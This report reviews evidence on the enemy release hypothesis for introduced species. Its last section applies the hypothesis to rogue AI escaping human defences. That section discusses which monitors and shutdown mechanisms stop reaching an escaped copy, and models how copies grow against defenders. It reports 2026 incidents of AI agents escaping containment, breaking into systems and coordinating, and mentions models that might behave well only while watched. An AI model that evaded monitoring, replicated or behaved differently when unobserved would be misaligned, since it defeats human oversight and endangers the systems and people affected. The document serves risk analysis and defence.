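Meta-analyses of introduced plants can't show whether introduced animals follow the same pattern. Heger and colleagues list 38 reviews and meta-analyses of enemy release published between 2001 and 2023. In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (2012), Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues knew of no meta-analysis of the hypothesis covering organisms other than plants. Ecologists have combined the evidence from plants and animals by counting tests that support the hypothesis and by averaging measured differences.

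### A near tie in 248 tests

Tina Heger and Jonathan Jeschke searched a large database of scientific papers for tests of the hypothesis in its broad 2012 wording and found 248 tests in 163 articles. They used each article's results and discussion to judge whether a test supported the hypothesis, questioned it or gave inconsistent results. They counted a test as inconsistent if, for example, the hypothesis held in two of four regions, or held for the number of enemy species but not for their abundance.

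Ryo, Jeschke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern*, report 105 tests that support the enemy release hypothesis (42%), 101 that question it (41%) and 42 that are inconsistent (17%). *When the novelty wears off* cites Heger and Jeschke for the claim that more evidence exists against the hypothesis than for it. These totals support that claim only if the inconsistent tests count as evidence against the hypothesis, which gives 143 tests against and 105 for.

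Heger and Jeschke arranged the tests in a hierarchy, with the general hypothesis at the top and narrower versions below, because two researchers with similar results can reach opposite verdicts if they have different versions in mind. They divided the tests by what researchers measured, what they compared and whether the enemies were specialists or generalists. They stopped at three levels because they thought more would be hard for readers to follow.

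Ryo and colleagues then applied a decision-tree algorithm to the same tests, using nine features of each test, including continent, habitat and number of species. The algorithm finds the feature that best separates the verdicts, splits the tests by that feature, and repeats this within each group until no further split is statistically significant. The table combines the main patterns from the two hierarchies.

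| Feature | More support | Less support |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers compared | One species in its native and introduced ranges | Introduced with native species; invasive with harmless introduced species; introduced species with and without enemies |
| Method | Observation | Experiment |
| What they measured | Infestation, damage | Performance |

The first row agrees with the smaller tally by Colautti and colleagues, in which biogeographic studies were also more favourable than community studies. The third row comes only from Heger and Jeschke's hierarchy. The algorithm did not separate infestation, damage and performance, which seems to contradict their hierarchy.

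This is probably because what researchers measure depends heavily on what they compare, so dividing the tests by one leaves little for the other to explain. The 2012 count by Jeschke and colleagues, which used an earlier set of 106 tests, shows how closely the two are linked.

| Comparison | Infestation | Damage | Performance | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native with introduced range | 21 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
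| Introduced with native species | 23 | 22 | 0 | 45 |
| Invasive with harmless introduced species | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Introduced species with and without enemies | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| All comparisons | 47 | 37 | 22 | 106 |

Only about a fifth of the tests examined whether a species benefits from having fewer enemies. These tests all compared the performance of introduced species with and without enemies. The other 84 did not measure performance, so they could support the hypothesis without evidence of a benefit.

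Even the 22 tests of performance need careful reading, because the meaning of a gain from removing enemies depends on where the test was done. A gain in the native range shows that enemies there reduce performance, while a gain in the introduced range shows that release is incomplete.

Experiments may support the hypothesis less often than observations do for a similar reason, which is that they more often test whether invaders benefit from losing enemies. The observations may still be correct. But this explanation does little to help the hypothesis, because the tests best able to show that losing enemies matters support it less often.

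The algorithm also found, unexpectedly, that more than 80% of the tests involving Asia supported the hypothesis. Of these 26 case studies, 13 were of species taken from Asia and 13 were of species brought there, and the two groups supported the hypothesis equally often. Ryo and colleagues have no explanation and warn that the pattern may be due to chance. An algorithm that searches many possible divisions of the data will sometimes find a meaningless one, and 26 case studies is a small sample.

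### What a count of verdicts leaves out

Like the tally by Colautti and colleagues, the count of 248 tests weights every test equally, regardless of the size of the sample or the difference. A study that finds 5% fewer parasites counts as much as one that finds 95% fewer, provided both differences are statistically significant.

Suppose introduced populations always have 30% less damage than native ones, a log response ratio of −0.36, and ten studies each estimate this with a standard error of 0.25. Each study has about a 30% chance of a significant result, so about three will support the hypothesis and seven won't. A meta-analysis of all ten would have a standard error of about 0.08, and its average would typically be more than four standard errors from zero. A reader who only counted significant results would conclude that the hypothesis usually fails, even though introduced populations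 have less damage in all ten cases.

Jeschke and colleagues tried to limit this problem in 2012. They counted a study that found no relationship as questioning a hypothesis only if its sample was large enough to have detected one. They classed clear patterns that fell short of significance as undecided. But the sample size needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, which can't be determined by counting verdicts.

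Even with a near tie in votes, the evidence favors a real difference between introduced and native populations. If there were none, about one test in 40 would still show a significant difference in the predicted direction by chance. At that rate, 105 supporting tests would require some 4,200 tests in total, so nearly 4,000 unsupportive ones would have to be missing from the published record. Selective publication has probably inflated the support, but hardly by that much. Many introduced species must therefore have fewer enemies or less damage, although the count doesn't show how large the difference is or whether it helps them.

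Ryo and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm for the count also gives a very rigorous test the same weight as a careless one. A comparison of two plants in one field therefore has as much influence as an experiment like the one on soapbush.

Heger and Jeschke's approach allows tests to be weighted. A 2014 conference abstract, *Testing major invasion hypotheses with the Hierarchy-of-Hypotheses approach*, reports that the weighted evidence for and against enemy release was still nearly equal overall. Support for specific versions of the hypothesis ranged from clear to almost none, so the choice of version mattered more than the overall total.

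### Support over time

In their 2012 count, Jeschke and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how six hypotheses about invasions compared and whether support for them was shrinking as studies accumulated. For each hypothesis, they compared roughly the first half of the published tests with the more recent half.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Tests | Supporting | Fall in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
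| Invasional meltdown | Invaders make it easier for other species to invade | 30 | 77% | 41 |
| Novel weapons | Invaders have traits, such as toxins, that native species have never met | 23 | 74% | 25 |
| Enemy release | The absence of enemies is a cause of invasion success | 106 | 54% | 10 |
| Biotic resistance | Places with more native species are harder to invade | 129 | 29% | 5 |
| Tens rule | About a tenth of species pass each stage of an invasion | 74 | 28% | 10 |
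| Island susceptibility | Islands are easier to invade than continents | 9 | 11% | 25 |

Support fell for all six hypotheses, and the decline across the whole set was statistically significant (p about 0.03), but this doesn't establish a decline for each hypothesis separately. Island susceptibility had nine tests and 11% support, so only one test can have been favourable, and the 25-point fall is entirely due to that test being an early one.

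For enemy release, Jeschke and colleagues call the decline slight. With about 53 tests in each half, a 10-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

Support for the hypothesis was 54% among the 106 tests that Jeschke and colleagues had found by early 2010, and 42% in the later collection of 248. If the later collection kept all the earlier tests and their verdicts, only about 34% of the 142 additional tests supported the hypothesis, which suggests a larger drop than the overall percentages show. That is a big assumption, since Heger and Jeschke may have changed some verdicts or added older papers that the first search missed.

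Ecologists have several explanations for such declines, with different implications for the early results. One is publication bias. Journals may readily publish evidence for a new idea, but publish contrary evidence only after the idea is well known. If so, the early studies exaggerated how often the hypothesis holds, even for the species they covered.

Another explanation is that researchers tend to notice a phenomenon first in an organism where it is strong, and then look for it in similar organisms. The early studies could then be right about their own species but a poor guide to others. If so, some cases of strong release are real, and the early literature would be a good place to find them.

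### Enemy pressure in 691 contrasts

Averaging measured differences avoids some of the faults of counting studies for and against enemy release. In a 2023 preprint, *How strong is enemy release*, Zeng, Schembri and colleagues compiled 691 comparisons between introduced and native populations of plants, animals and algae, on land and in water.

| Comparison | Contrasts | Average enemy pressure on the introduced population | Log response ratio |
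|---|---|---|---|
| Same species in its native range | 311 | 30% of the native level | ln 0.30 = −1.20 |
| Native species of the same genus | 380 | 57% of the native level | ln 0.57 = −0.56 |

On the logarithmic scale, the biogeographic difference is about twice as large as the community difference. Both averages suggest lower enemy pressure on introduced species, so the results of the two designs differ in size rather than direction. Counting verdicts made the disagreement look deeper because a community study with a modest difference and a small sample often fails to reach significance.

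The two averages are hard to reconcile. Suppose a species has an enemy pressure of 100 at home and 30 abroad. If 30 is 57% of the pressure on its native relatives abroad, those relatives have a pressure of about 53, roughly half of what the introduced species had at home. Since people have carried species in every direction, there is no obvious reason for native species in the receiving regions to have half the enemy pressure of native species elsewhere.

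One explanation for the gap is that the averages come from different sets of species, so combining them this way is misleading. Another is source-region bias, which would make the biogeographic figure too low. Species that people transport may also tend to be common and widespread at home, and such species have more recorded enemies than rare ones. If so, they had more enemies to lose than a typical native species, and the gap would be partly real.

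Enemy pressure was higher on the introduced population in 36% of the contrasts (about 250). The average fall can still be large, but only if the contrasts vary very widely. Combining the two designs gives an average log response ratio of about −0.85. If the values follow a bell curve and 36% are above zero, their standard deviation is about 2.4. The middle two-thirds of the contrasts would then range from about 4% of the native level to more than four times that level.

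This calculation is rough, and some of the spread must come from small samples, since a study of a few plants can easily over- or underestimate how many enemies they have. But it shows why the average poorly predicts the result for any particular species. A manager who knew only that a species was introduced would expect it to have fewer enemies than at home, and would be wrong fairly often.

Some of the variation depends on the type of organism. Zeng and colleagues found stronger enemy release in molluscs and fish, and weaker enemy release in insects and algae. Jeschke and colleagues had found no significant difference in support between plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. Both results may be right, because invertebrates include molluscs and insects, and a group that combines the strongest and weakest cases can look average. Most of the tests in the 2012 count were also of land plants,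 which left few for comparing animals.

### From fewer enemies to fitness

Across the 691 contrasts, the differences shrink as the measurements get closer to fitness, the outcome the hypothesis is about. Zeng and colleagues found a consistently strong reduction in enemy diversity, an intermediate reduction in damage, and no significant difference in fitness (how well an organism survives and reproduces). They conclude that having fewer enemies does not always lead to higher fitness.

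Some of this decline would occur even if every introduced species benefited fully from escaping its enemies. Damage can fall less than the number of enemy species if the most harmful ones remain, and fitness changes less than damage because enemies usually reduce fitness only partially.

Suppose harm is proportional to enemy pressure, and pressure abroad is 30% of its native level, which is the average. A species that could produce 100 offspring without enemies and loses 20 of them to enemies at home would lose six abroad. The table shows how the gain depends on the loss at home.

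| Offspring lost to enemies at home | Offspring at home | Offspring abroad | Log response ratio for fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 98.5 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 80 | 94 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 60 | 88 | 0.38 |

The log response ratio for enemy pressure is −1.20 in all three rows. In the second row, even losing every enemy would raise the ratio for fitness only to 0.22. The hypothesis therefore predicts a strong effect on enemies and a weak one on fitness for a species that its enemies harmed moderately. Which row is realistic depends on the native enemy effect. Prior, Powell and colleagues (2015) found in *Insights from community ecology into the role of enemy release* that this effect varies widely among organisms.

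A non-significant average also doesn't show that the true average is zero. Suppose the pooled log response ratio for fitness were 0.15 with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.39, so introduced populations could be anywhere from 8% less fit to 47% fitter. The estimate would be non-significant, but closer to the 0.16 in the table than to zero. A study can rule out a worthwhile benefit only if its interval is narrow enough to exclude one.

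Another reason fitness is harder to measure than enemy numbers is that climate, soil and competitors also affect how many offspring an organism leaves, adding variation unrelated to enemies. The same number of studies will therefore usually give a less precise estimate of fitness than of the number of parasite species.

A pooled average for fitness combines populations in which a small benefit can matter with populations in which it might not. If an introduced species leaves 5% more offspring in each generation and nothing else limits its growth, after 20 generations it will be 2.7 times as numerous as it would have been otherwise. In a crowded population, the same 5% might make no difference.

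### Averages that ignore ecological context

Brian and Catford object to such pooling because it mixes cases where losing enemies should help a great deal with cases where it should hardly help at all. They argue that the effect of enemy release on performance is the product of enemy impact, enemy diversity and host adaptation, so a large change in one factor has little effect if another is close to zero.

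The size of each factor depends on the ecological context. Brian and Catford describe seven contexts: time since introduction, resource supply, relatedness to native species, the type of enemy, the number of separate introductions, how strongly growth trades off against defence, and how far the host and its enemies are out of step in time or space. For example, an insect that hatches after a plant has finished flowering can't eat its flowers.

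Brian and Catford report that more than 80% of meta-analyses ignore ecological contexts that can change the findings, and they re-analysed a recent synthesis of enemy release to show the problem.

Meta-analyses of enemy release can disagree even when every study in them is correct, because they may draw on different mixes of conditions. Suppose, as an invented example, that losing enemies raises a species' performance by a log response ratio of 0.40 on fertile ground and lowers it by 0.10 on poor ground, perhaps because the species also lost useful organisms. A meta-analysis with eight studies from fertile ground and two from poor ground would average 0.30 and appear to support the enemy release hypothesis. With two from fertile ground and eight from poor ground, the average would be zero. Neither average would describe the effect on either kind of ground.

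Tests of enemy release can give different results in different contexts, even within one study. The results varied with the kind of enemy in *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* and with crowding in Walsh-Antzak and Erickson's fig fly experiment.

The argument is persuasive as a criticism of averages, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test. If each of the seven contexts had only two states, there would be 128 combinations, and the 691 contrasts would average about five per combination, with far fewer that measured fitness. With so many contexts, an ecologist could explain almost any result after seeing it. The framework will be more useful if researchers state in advance which species should benefit, and where.

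Syntheses have barely tested whether these contexts matter. Of the nine features that Ryo and colleagues gave their algorithm, only the type of enemy is among Brian and Catford's seven contexts. It produced no significant division of the tests, but this is weak evidence that it does not matter, because few of the tests dealt with specialist enemies. Ryo and colleagues list the scarcity of such tests among the main gaps in the research, along with the shortage of experiments that compare introduced species with and without enemies.

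Time since introduction could explain many of the mixed results. *When the novelty wears off* argues that release may last as little as 50 years, but most research is on plants that have been present long enough to accumulate new enemies. Many studies may therefore have looked for release after it had ended. However, Xirocostas and colleagues found no link between release and time since introduction in the 16 plants they studied.

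## What the record implies for AI systems that escape human defences

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. If it escapes the monitoring and security that used to restrain it, it is somewhat like a species that has left its parasites and predators behind. Biologists and journalists have compared AI to living things that spread out of control, but the most developed comparisons are about how AI might evolve rather than about enemy release.

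### AI that evolves around its controls

The fullest biological argument comes from *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (PNAS, April 2026). Evolution requires things that multiply, differences that the copies inherit, and some variants that spread faster than others. It doesn't require DNA or cells, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out in discussing the paper. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which AI systems get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where systems copy themselves in an open environment and those that spread best become common. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, because even very simple digital organisms have evolved these.

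They also argue that any imperfect attempt to control such systems would favour the ones best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system are running, and ten have a change that makes them harder to detect. Each month, every copy makes one copy of itself, and defenders then remove 90% of the ordinary copies and 20% of the evasive ones. The total falls to 214, then 65, then 49, but rises to 67 in the fourth month, when 98% of the copies are evasive. Defenders who tracked only the total would think for the first three months that their efforts were working.

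The example works only if copies differ and pass their differences on. Exact copies of one model are all equally easy to detect, so removing some of them leaves the rest no more evasive than before. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that regulators should look for:

- the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- its prompts, memories, code or other components persist from one instance to the next;
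- something changes those components, such as fine-tuning or self-modification;
- some variants do better than others, for instance by earning money or evading removal;
- the system can act on the outside world, through browsers or cloud services for example.

Müller and colleagues usually compare AI to resistant bacteria. Neither their paper's abstract nor their July reply to a critic mentions invasive species. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, puts the phrase in quotation marks, but nobody in the article says it. The biologist Rainey (2023) had earlier compared self-replicating AI to "viruses or other invasive organisms". Perrigo (2026) made the comparison in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

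The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied to the paper in a PNAS letter in July, arguing that AI is domesticated, not feral. He makes the argument at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and in a magazine version, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). People still choose which AI systems to keep and copy, and they mostly choose obedient ones. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, ranks its agents by their scores on tests that people set. Müller and colleagues object that when developers release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), thousands of users can modify it for their own purposes. Boudry answers that dog breeding was still breeding even though thousands of people did it for their own purposes.

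Müller and colleagues also object that farmers breed animals for traits that don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry points to chess programs, which became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence that AI agents will stay controllable, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can write code, use accounts and send messages. But it does show that a system can become more capable without developing a drive to escape.

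Boudry and Simon Friederich said in *The Selfish Machine* that AI reproducing without supervision would be dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) agree about the danger but not about how close such reproduction is. In *Reply to Boudry*, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet evolution, but say that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

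Enemy release concerns what happens to a system as it already is when defences stop reaching it, so it doesn't depend on who is right about evolution. The rogue replication threat model from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is closer to this. In it, AI agents outside human control obtain money and computing power and use them to run more copies of themselves, without the copies needing to change.

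### Which defences still reach an escaped system

Müller and colleagues' reply, Boudry's essays, and Rana and Singh's letter do not mention the enemy release hypothesis. Applying it to AI is this report's inference from the ecological studies, and these writers might reject that inference.

For an AI system, the counterpart of an enemy is a defence, meaning anything people do that stops the system from acting, gaining resources or making copies of itself. Researchers can then ask which defences no longer reach the system (enemy loss), whether those defences limited it before (the native enemy effect), and whether their absence lets it gain resources or make copies (release).

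The answer to the first depends mainly on where the model is running.

| Defence | Model running on its developer's computers | Copy running somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Developer monitoring | Covers the model's inputs, outputs and actions | Ends, unless the copy contacts the developer's systems |
| Shutdown | The developer can stop the model directly | Only someone with control of the computer can stop it |
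| Account suspension | The developer or an outside company can cut off access | Outside companies can still close accounts, but the copy may find others |
| Security teams | Protect the developer's systems and outside ones | Still protect outside systems, some much better than others |
| Law | Applies to the developer | Applies to hosting companies, banks and anyone who helps the copy |

Security teams and the law resemble generalist enemies, since they also deal with human intruders and ordinary malware. A monitor built for one developer's models is more like a specialist. Introduced plants tend to lose specialist insects and meet new generalists, and an escaped AI would probably likewise lose its developer's monitors and meet new security teams.

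Counting lost defences would be as misleading as counting lost parasites, and for an extra reason. The formula for release adds up the harm done by each enemy separately, but many defences work only in combination. Monitoring by itself stops nothing, because somebody has to act on the warning:

chance of stopping an action = chance of detecting it × chance of stopping it once detected

If a developer detects 90% of an AI's forbidden actions and can stop 95% of those it detects, it stops about 86% of all forbidden actions. Suppose a copy of the AI then moves to a computer where people can stop only 10% of the actions they detect. Even if they still detect 90% of forbidden actions, they will stop only 9%, so escaping one defence has made the other, detection, nearly useless.

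Some defences could travel with a system. Rana and Singh propose that developers sign each version of an agent and be able to revoke the signature. If hosting companies agreed to run only agents with a valid signature, revoking it would affect copies beyond the developer's own computers. Revocation would have no effect on a machine whose owner ignored signatures.

### Whether the defences mattered before

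A species can gain little directly by losing enemies that barely affected it, and the same should be true of an AI system that escapes human defences that barely restrained it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that current models want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and will sit idle unless asked to do something. If so, a shutdown switch that nobody has ever needed to use was not restraining the model, and the model gains nothing directly by escaping it.

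But a defence that rarely intervenes may still be effective. Developers retrain models that behave badly, so monitoring can shape a model's behaviour long before anyone has to shut it down. Similarly, a plant with strong toxins may have almost no leaf damage, even though it uses resources to keep insects away. The equivalent of compensatory release would be a system that stopped behaving well once bad behaviour no longer led to retraining. That could happen slowly, as other people modified the copies, or at once, if the system had behaved well only because it was monitored. A record of how often the monitors intervened would not be enough to tell these cases apart.

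Testing AI models with some safeguards removed can help show what they can do. Furze (2026) reports in *Rogue AI* that OpenAI did this in July 2026 with ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws. The company relaxed some of its usual cybersecurity safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to keep the models off the internet. The isolation failed, which led to the Hugging Face incident.

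As a test of the safeguards, this was half of an exclusion experiment, because it shows only what the models did without certain safeguards. To find out how much those safeguards had been limiting the models, OpenAI would have to run the same models on the same tasks with the safeguards in place. It would also need to remove safeguards both one at a time and several together. Soapbush in Costa Rica gained more from insecticide and fungicide together than the sum of its gains from each alone, and a model might likewise do little when one safeguard is missing but a great deal when two are.

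### Whether escape brings resources or copies

Answering the third question requires a measure of success, such as the number of copies running or the computing power they control. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, running them on other computers, and staying there for a long time. In 2025 they tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found that the models were not yet a credible threat, but succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. The best models are now well ahead of those five, and Müller and colleagues cite some more recent self-copying experiments.

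These tests measure ability, whereas release is a change in performance caused by the loss of defences. A model that makes ten copies when nobody tries to stop it might make nine or none against active defenders. An experiment comparable to the best plant studies would run the same agent on the same task in four settings: its developer's environment and an outside one, each with and without active defenders. If the defenders reduced the number of copies much more in the developer's environment than outside it, that would be evidence of release.

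According to a comment on the LessWrong post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, researchers first used autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, because it was concrete, easy to measure and roughly correlated with other dangers. The comment adds that people later began to treat it as a threat in its own right. Ecologists had a similar problem with parasite counts, which are easy to compile but only loosely related to how well a species does.

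### New defences and lost support

Even if a system loses important defences, the outcome also depends on what defences exist where it arrives and what support it has lost. A simple model combines these. Let g be the average number of new copies that each copy sets up in a month, and d the share of all copies that defenders then shut down:

monthly growth factor = (1 + g) × (1 − d)

The numbers below are invented.

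| Situation | g | d | Monthly factor | 100 copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences, plenty of computing power | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 28 |
| Weak defences, plenty of computing power | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 892 |
| Weak defences, little computing power | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 61 |

The first two rows show release, because halving the share that defenders remove turns a decline into rapid growth. In the third row the defences are just as weak, but the copies dwindle because they can't set up replacements fast enough. The number of copies grows only if d is less than g ÷ (1 + g), which is 33% in the first two rows and 17% in the third. A system with less support can therefore survive only if the defences are weaker.

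Some of the defences an escaped AI would face already exist. Banks look for fraud, and cloud companies look for stolen accounts and unpaid bills. Boudry compares feral AI to computer viruses, which defenders have fought for decades without a catastrophe, and expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones.

Some defences may appear only after the damage is done. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, describes the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in November 1988. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Computer specialists founded a dedicated emergency response team only after the outbreak, though it may have helped against later worms.

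An escaped system also loses support, as introduced plants lose pollinators. Its developer had supplied computing power, electricity, engineers and regular improvements. Large models need many expensive chips, so most computers can't run them, and a sudden rise in the use of computers that can may attract attention. The copy would fall behind because its former developer would keep training better models, while the copy would have to improve itself with much less computing power. Defenders could use some of those better models, so the copy would face stronger opponents over time even if nobody was looking for it in particular, much as introduced plants acquire new insects and diseases.

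Lost support could be less of a problem for AI than for plants. An AI agent might earn, borrow or steal computing power, whereas a plant can't buy pollinators. People might also help the AI. According to another comment on the LessWrong post, replication with human help will be feasible before fully autonomous replication is. Crops are a partial parallel, since farmers spread them across continents by planting and tending them. A system that relied on human helpers would be easier to sustain but also easier to stop, because police and courts can act against the helpers.

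### Escape and runaway growth

Nearly every introduced species loses enemies, yet fewer than a tenth are known to be invasive. An AI system's escape from some defences is therefore poor evidence that it will spread. But the figure for species can't be used to estimate the system's chance of spreading, because it describes plants and animals that had already established themselves in new regions, and there is no comparable population of escaped AI systems to count.

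Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by early September in which AI agents escaped the software environments meant to contain them. Azhar reports that OpenAI alone identified six further incidents. In at least one case, agents that had reached the internet coordinated with one another there, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Furze reports that three of the largest AI companies admitted within a fortnight that their models had broken into other people's computer systems.

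These incidents show that containment can fail and that current models can affect systems they were never meant to touch. That isn't enough to show that a model copied its weights to an outside computer, kept running after its developer tried to stop it, or gained resources it could use to grow. An agent can break into another company's computers while the model itself stays on its developer's machines, where the developer can still switch it off.

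A system can be outside its developer's control whatever its motives. An agent that persists too far with an assigned task can do the same damage as one whose goal is to escape, and the same defences have to stop both. This holds even if Techdirt is right to object that the word "rogue" attributes human motives to software, and Furze is right that none of the incidents involved a rogue AI.

Studies of established species omit introductions that failed. Reports of AI incidents have a different bias, because they include only incidents that someone detected. A system good at hiding would be the least likely to appear in these reports, so they could make escaped AI look less capable than it is.

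### Weak evidence of release and safety

The evidence that losing enemies improves performance is weak: in the pooled data on plants, animals and algae, introduced populations had fewer enemies but no significant gain in fitness. Taking comfort from this would also be wrong, because losing enemies is only one possible cause of success, and many invaders succeed for other reasons.

The introduced plants in the New Zealand experiment lost nearly a third of their weight to local herbivores and still outgrew their neighbours. Houndstongue populations grew faster mainly because of disturbed ground, not because their specialist enemies were absent. An AI system might likewise spread despite facing all the same defences as before, because it worked very quickly or had many poorly protected computers to exploit. In the growth model, raising g has the same effect as lowering d, so showing that escape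 does not change d would not show that the system is safe.

A defence can help a rogue system if it restricts that system's rivals more. The fig fly in the parasitoid experiment benefited because the wasps killed more of its competitors. Developers often limit what their models will do in cybersecurity, and these limits may apply to the models that defenders use but not to a modified copy running elsewhere. Whether that matters depends on how much defenders need the restricted abilities and whether the developer gives them special access.

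### Where the comparison breaks down

People have good reason to be wary of comparing AI to organisms. *Instrumental succession* (2026) warns that much speculation about AI assumes it will behave like living things, especially humans, even though evolution shaped organisms to reproduce and engineers built AI for other purposes. Four differences between organisms and AI affect what we can infer about AI from enemy release.

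Unlike plants and their parasites, AI systems and the people defending against them can both plan. Introduced plants in the United States took centuries to collect new diseases, whereas a company can change its security within hours of an incident. But a capable AI system may also be able to learn about the defences it faces, and might seek out places that the most effective ones don't reach. Plants lose parasites partly by luck, and the formula for missing the boat, (1 − p)ⁿ, assumes that founders are drawn at random, so it would underestimate what such a system could escape.

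Second, AI has no coevolved enemies. Many insects have adapted to a particular plant over a very long time, but people have had little time to build defences against AI agents. Escaping defences designed for AI might not help a system much if those defences were never very good. An escaped system would also be new to the security teams it met. In ecology, unfamiliarity can hurt the newcomer, as when introduced plants met native grazers, or the native animals, as when the brown tree snake arrived on Guam.

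The Guam example also bears on Boudry's reassurance that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that arms races between species rarely end in permanent victory. In this comparison, the AI is the parasite or predator, and people are its host or prey. Boudry's generalisation fits species with a long shared history better than it fits newcomers. The fungal parasite that American crayfish brought to Europe wiped out most populations of native crayfish, which had not evolved with it. Such disasters are most likely in invasions, and a rogue AI would resemble a newcomer more than a long-established parasite. But people can respond faster than crayfish can evolve, so the comparison doesn't show that people would lose.

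The third difference is that copies of an AI can share what they learn. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could pass on acquired improvements and redesign itself deliberately, without waiting for random mutations. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* adds that fruit flies can change meaningfully in fewer than ten generations and that AI could adapt even faster. Bacteria can pass genes for antibiotic resistance directly to one another, so TechRadar overstates the contrast when it describes instant sharing across a whole population as impossible in nature.

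Sharing also puts the copies at risk, because they need to communicate and defenders may be able to find or cut the connection. Nearly identical copies also have the same weaknesses. If each of ten copies independently had a 20% chance of being found, the chance of defenders finding all ten would be about one in ten million. If any method that found one copy also found the rest, the chance would be 20%. Small founding groups with little genetic variety may be vulnerable in the same way. Defenders can also share what they learn, so a company that identifies one copy can help others find the rest.

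The last difference is that ecologists pool hundreds of comparisons to estimate a typical effect, but with AI a single severe case may matter more than the average. Suppose 99 escapes in 100 cost $100,000 each and the other costs $10 billion. The average cost is about $100 million, and almost all of it comes from one escape. Someone who observed 20 escapes would have an 82% chance of seeing only $100,000 ones. A short run of minor incidents is therefore weak evidence that a disaster is impossible, even if every report is complete.

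Müller and colleagues conclude that people should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that such precaution can do more harm than good, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. The example is a fair warning against restricting all AI because some of it might escape. It has less force against narrow measures that would do little harm, and Boudry himself supports one, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), security experts also favour tighter oversight over panic. These measures aim to prevent escape or uncontrolled copying, so they don't depend on showing that a rogue AI would benefit from enemy release.
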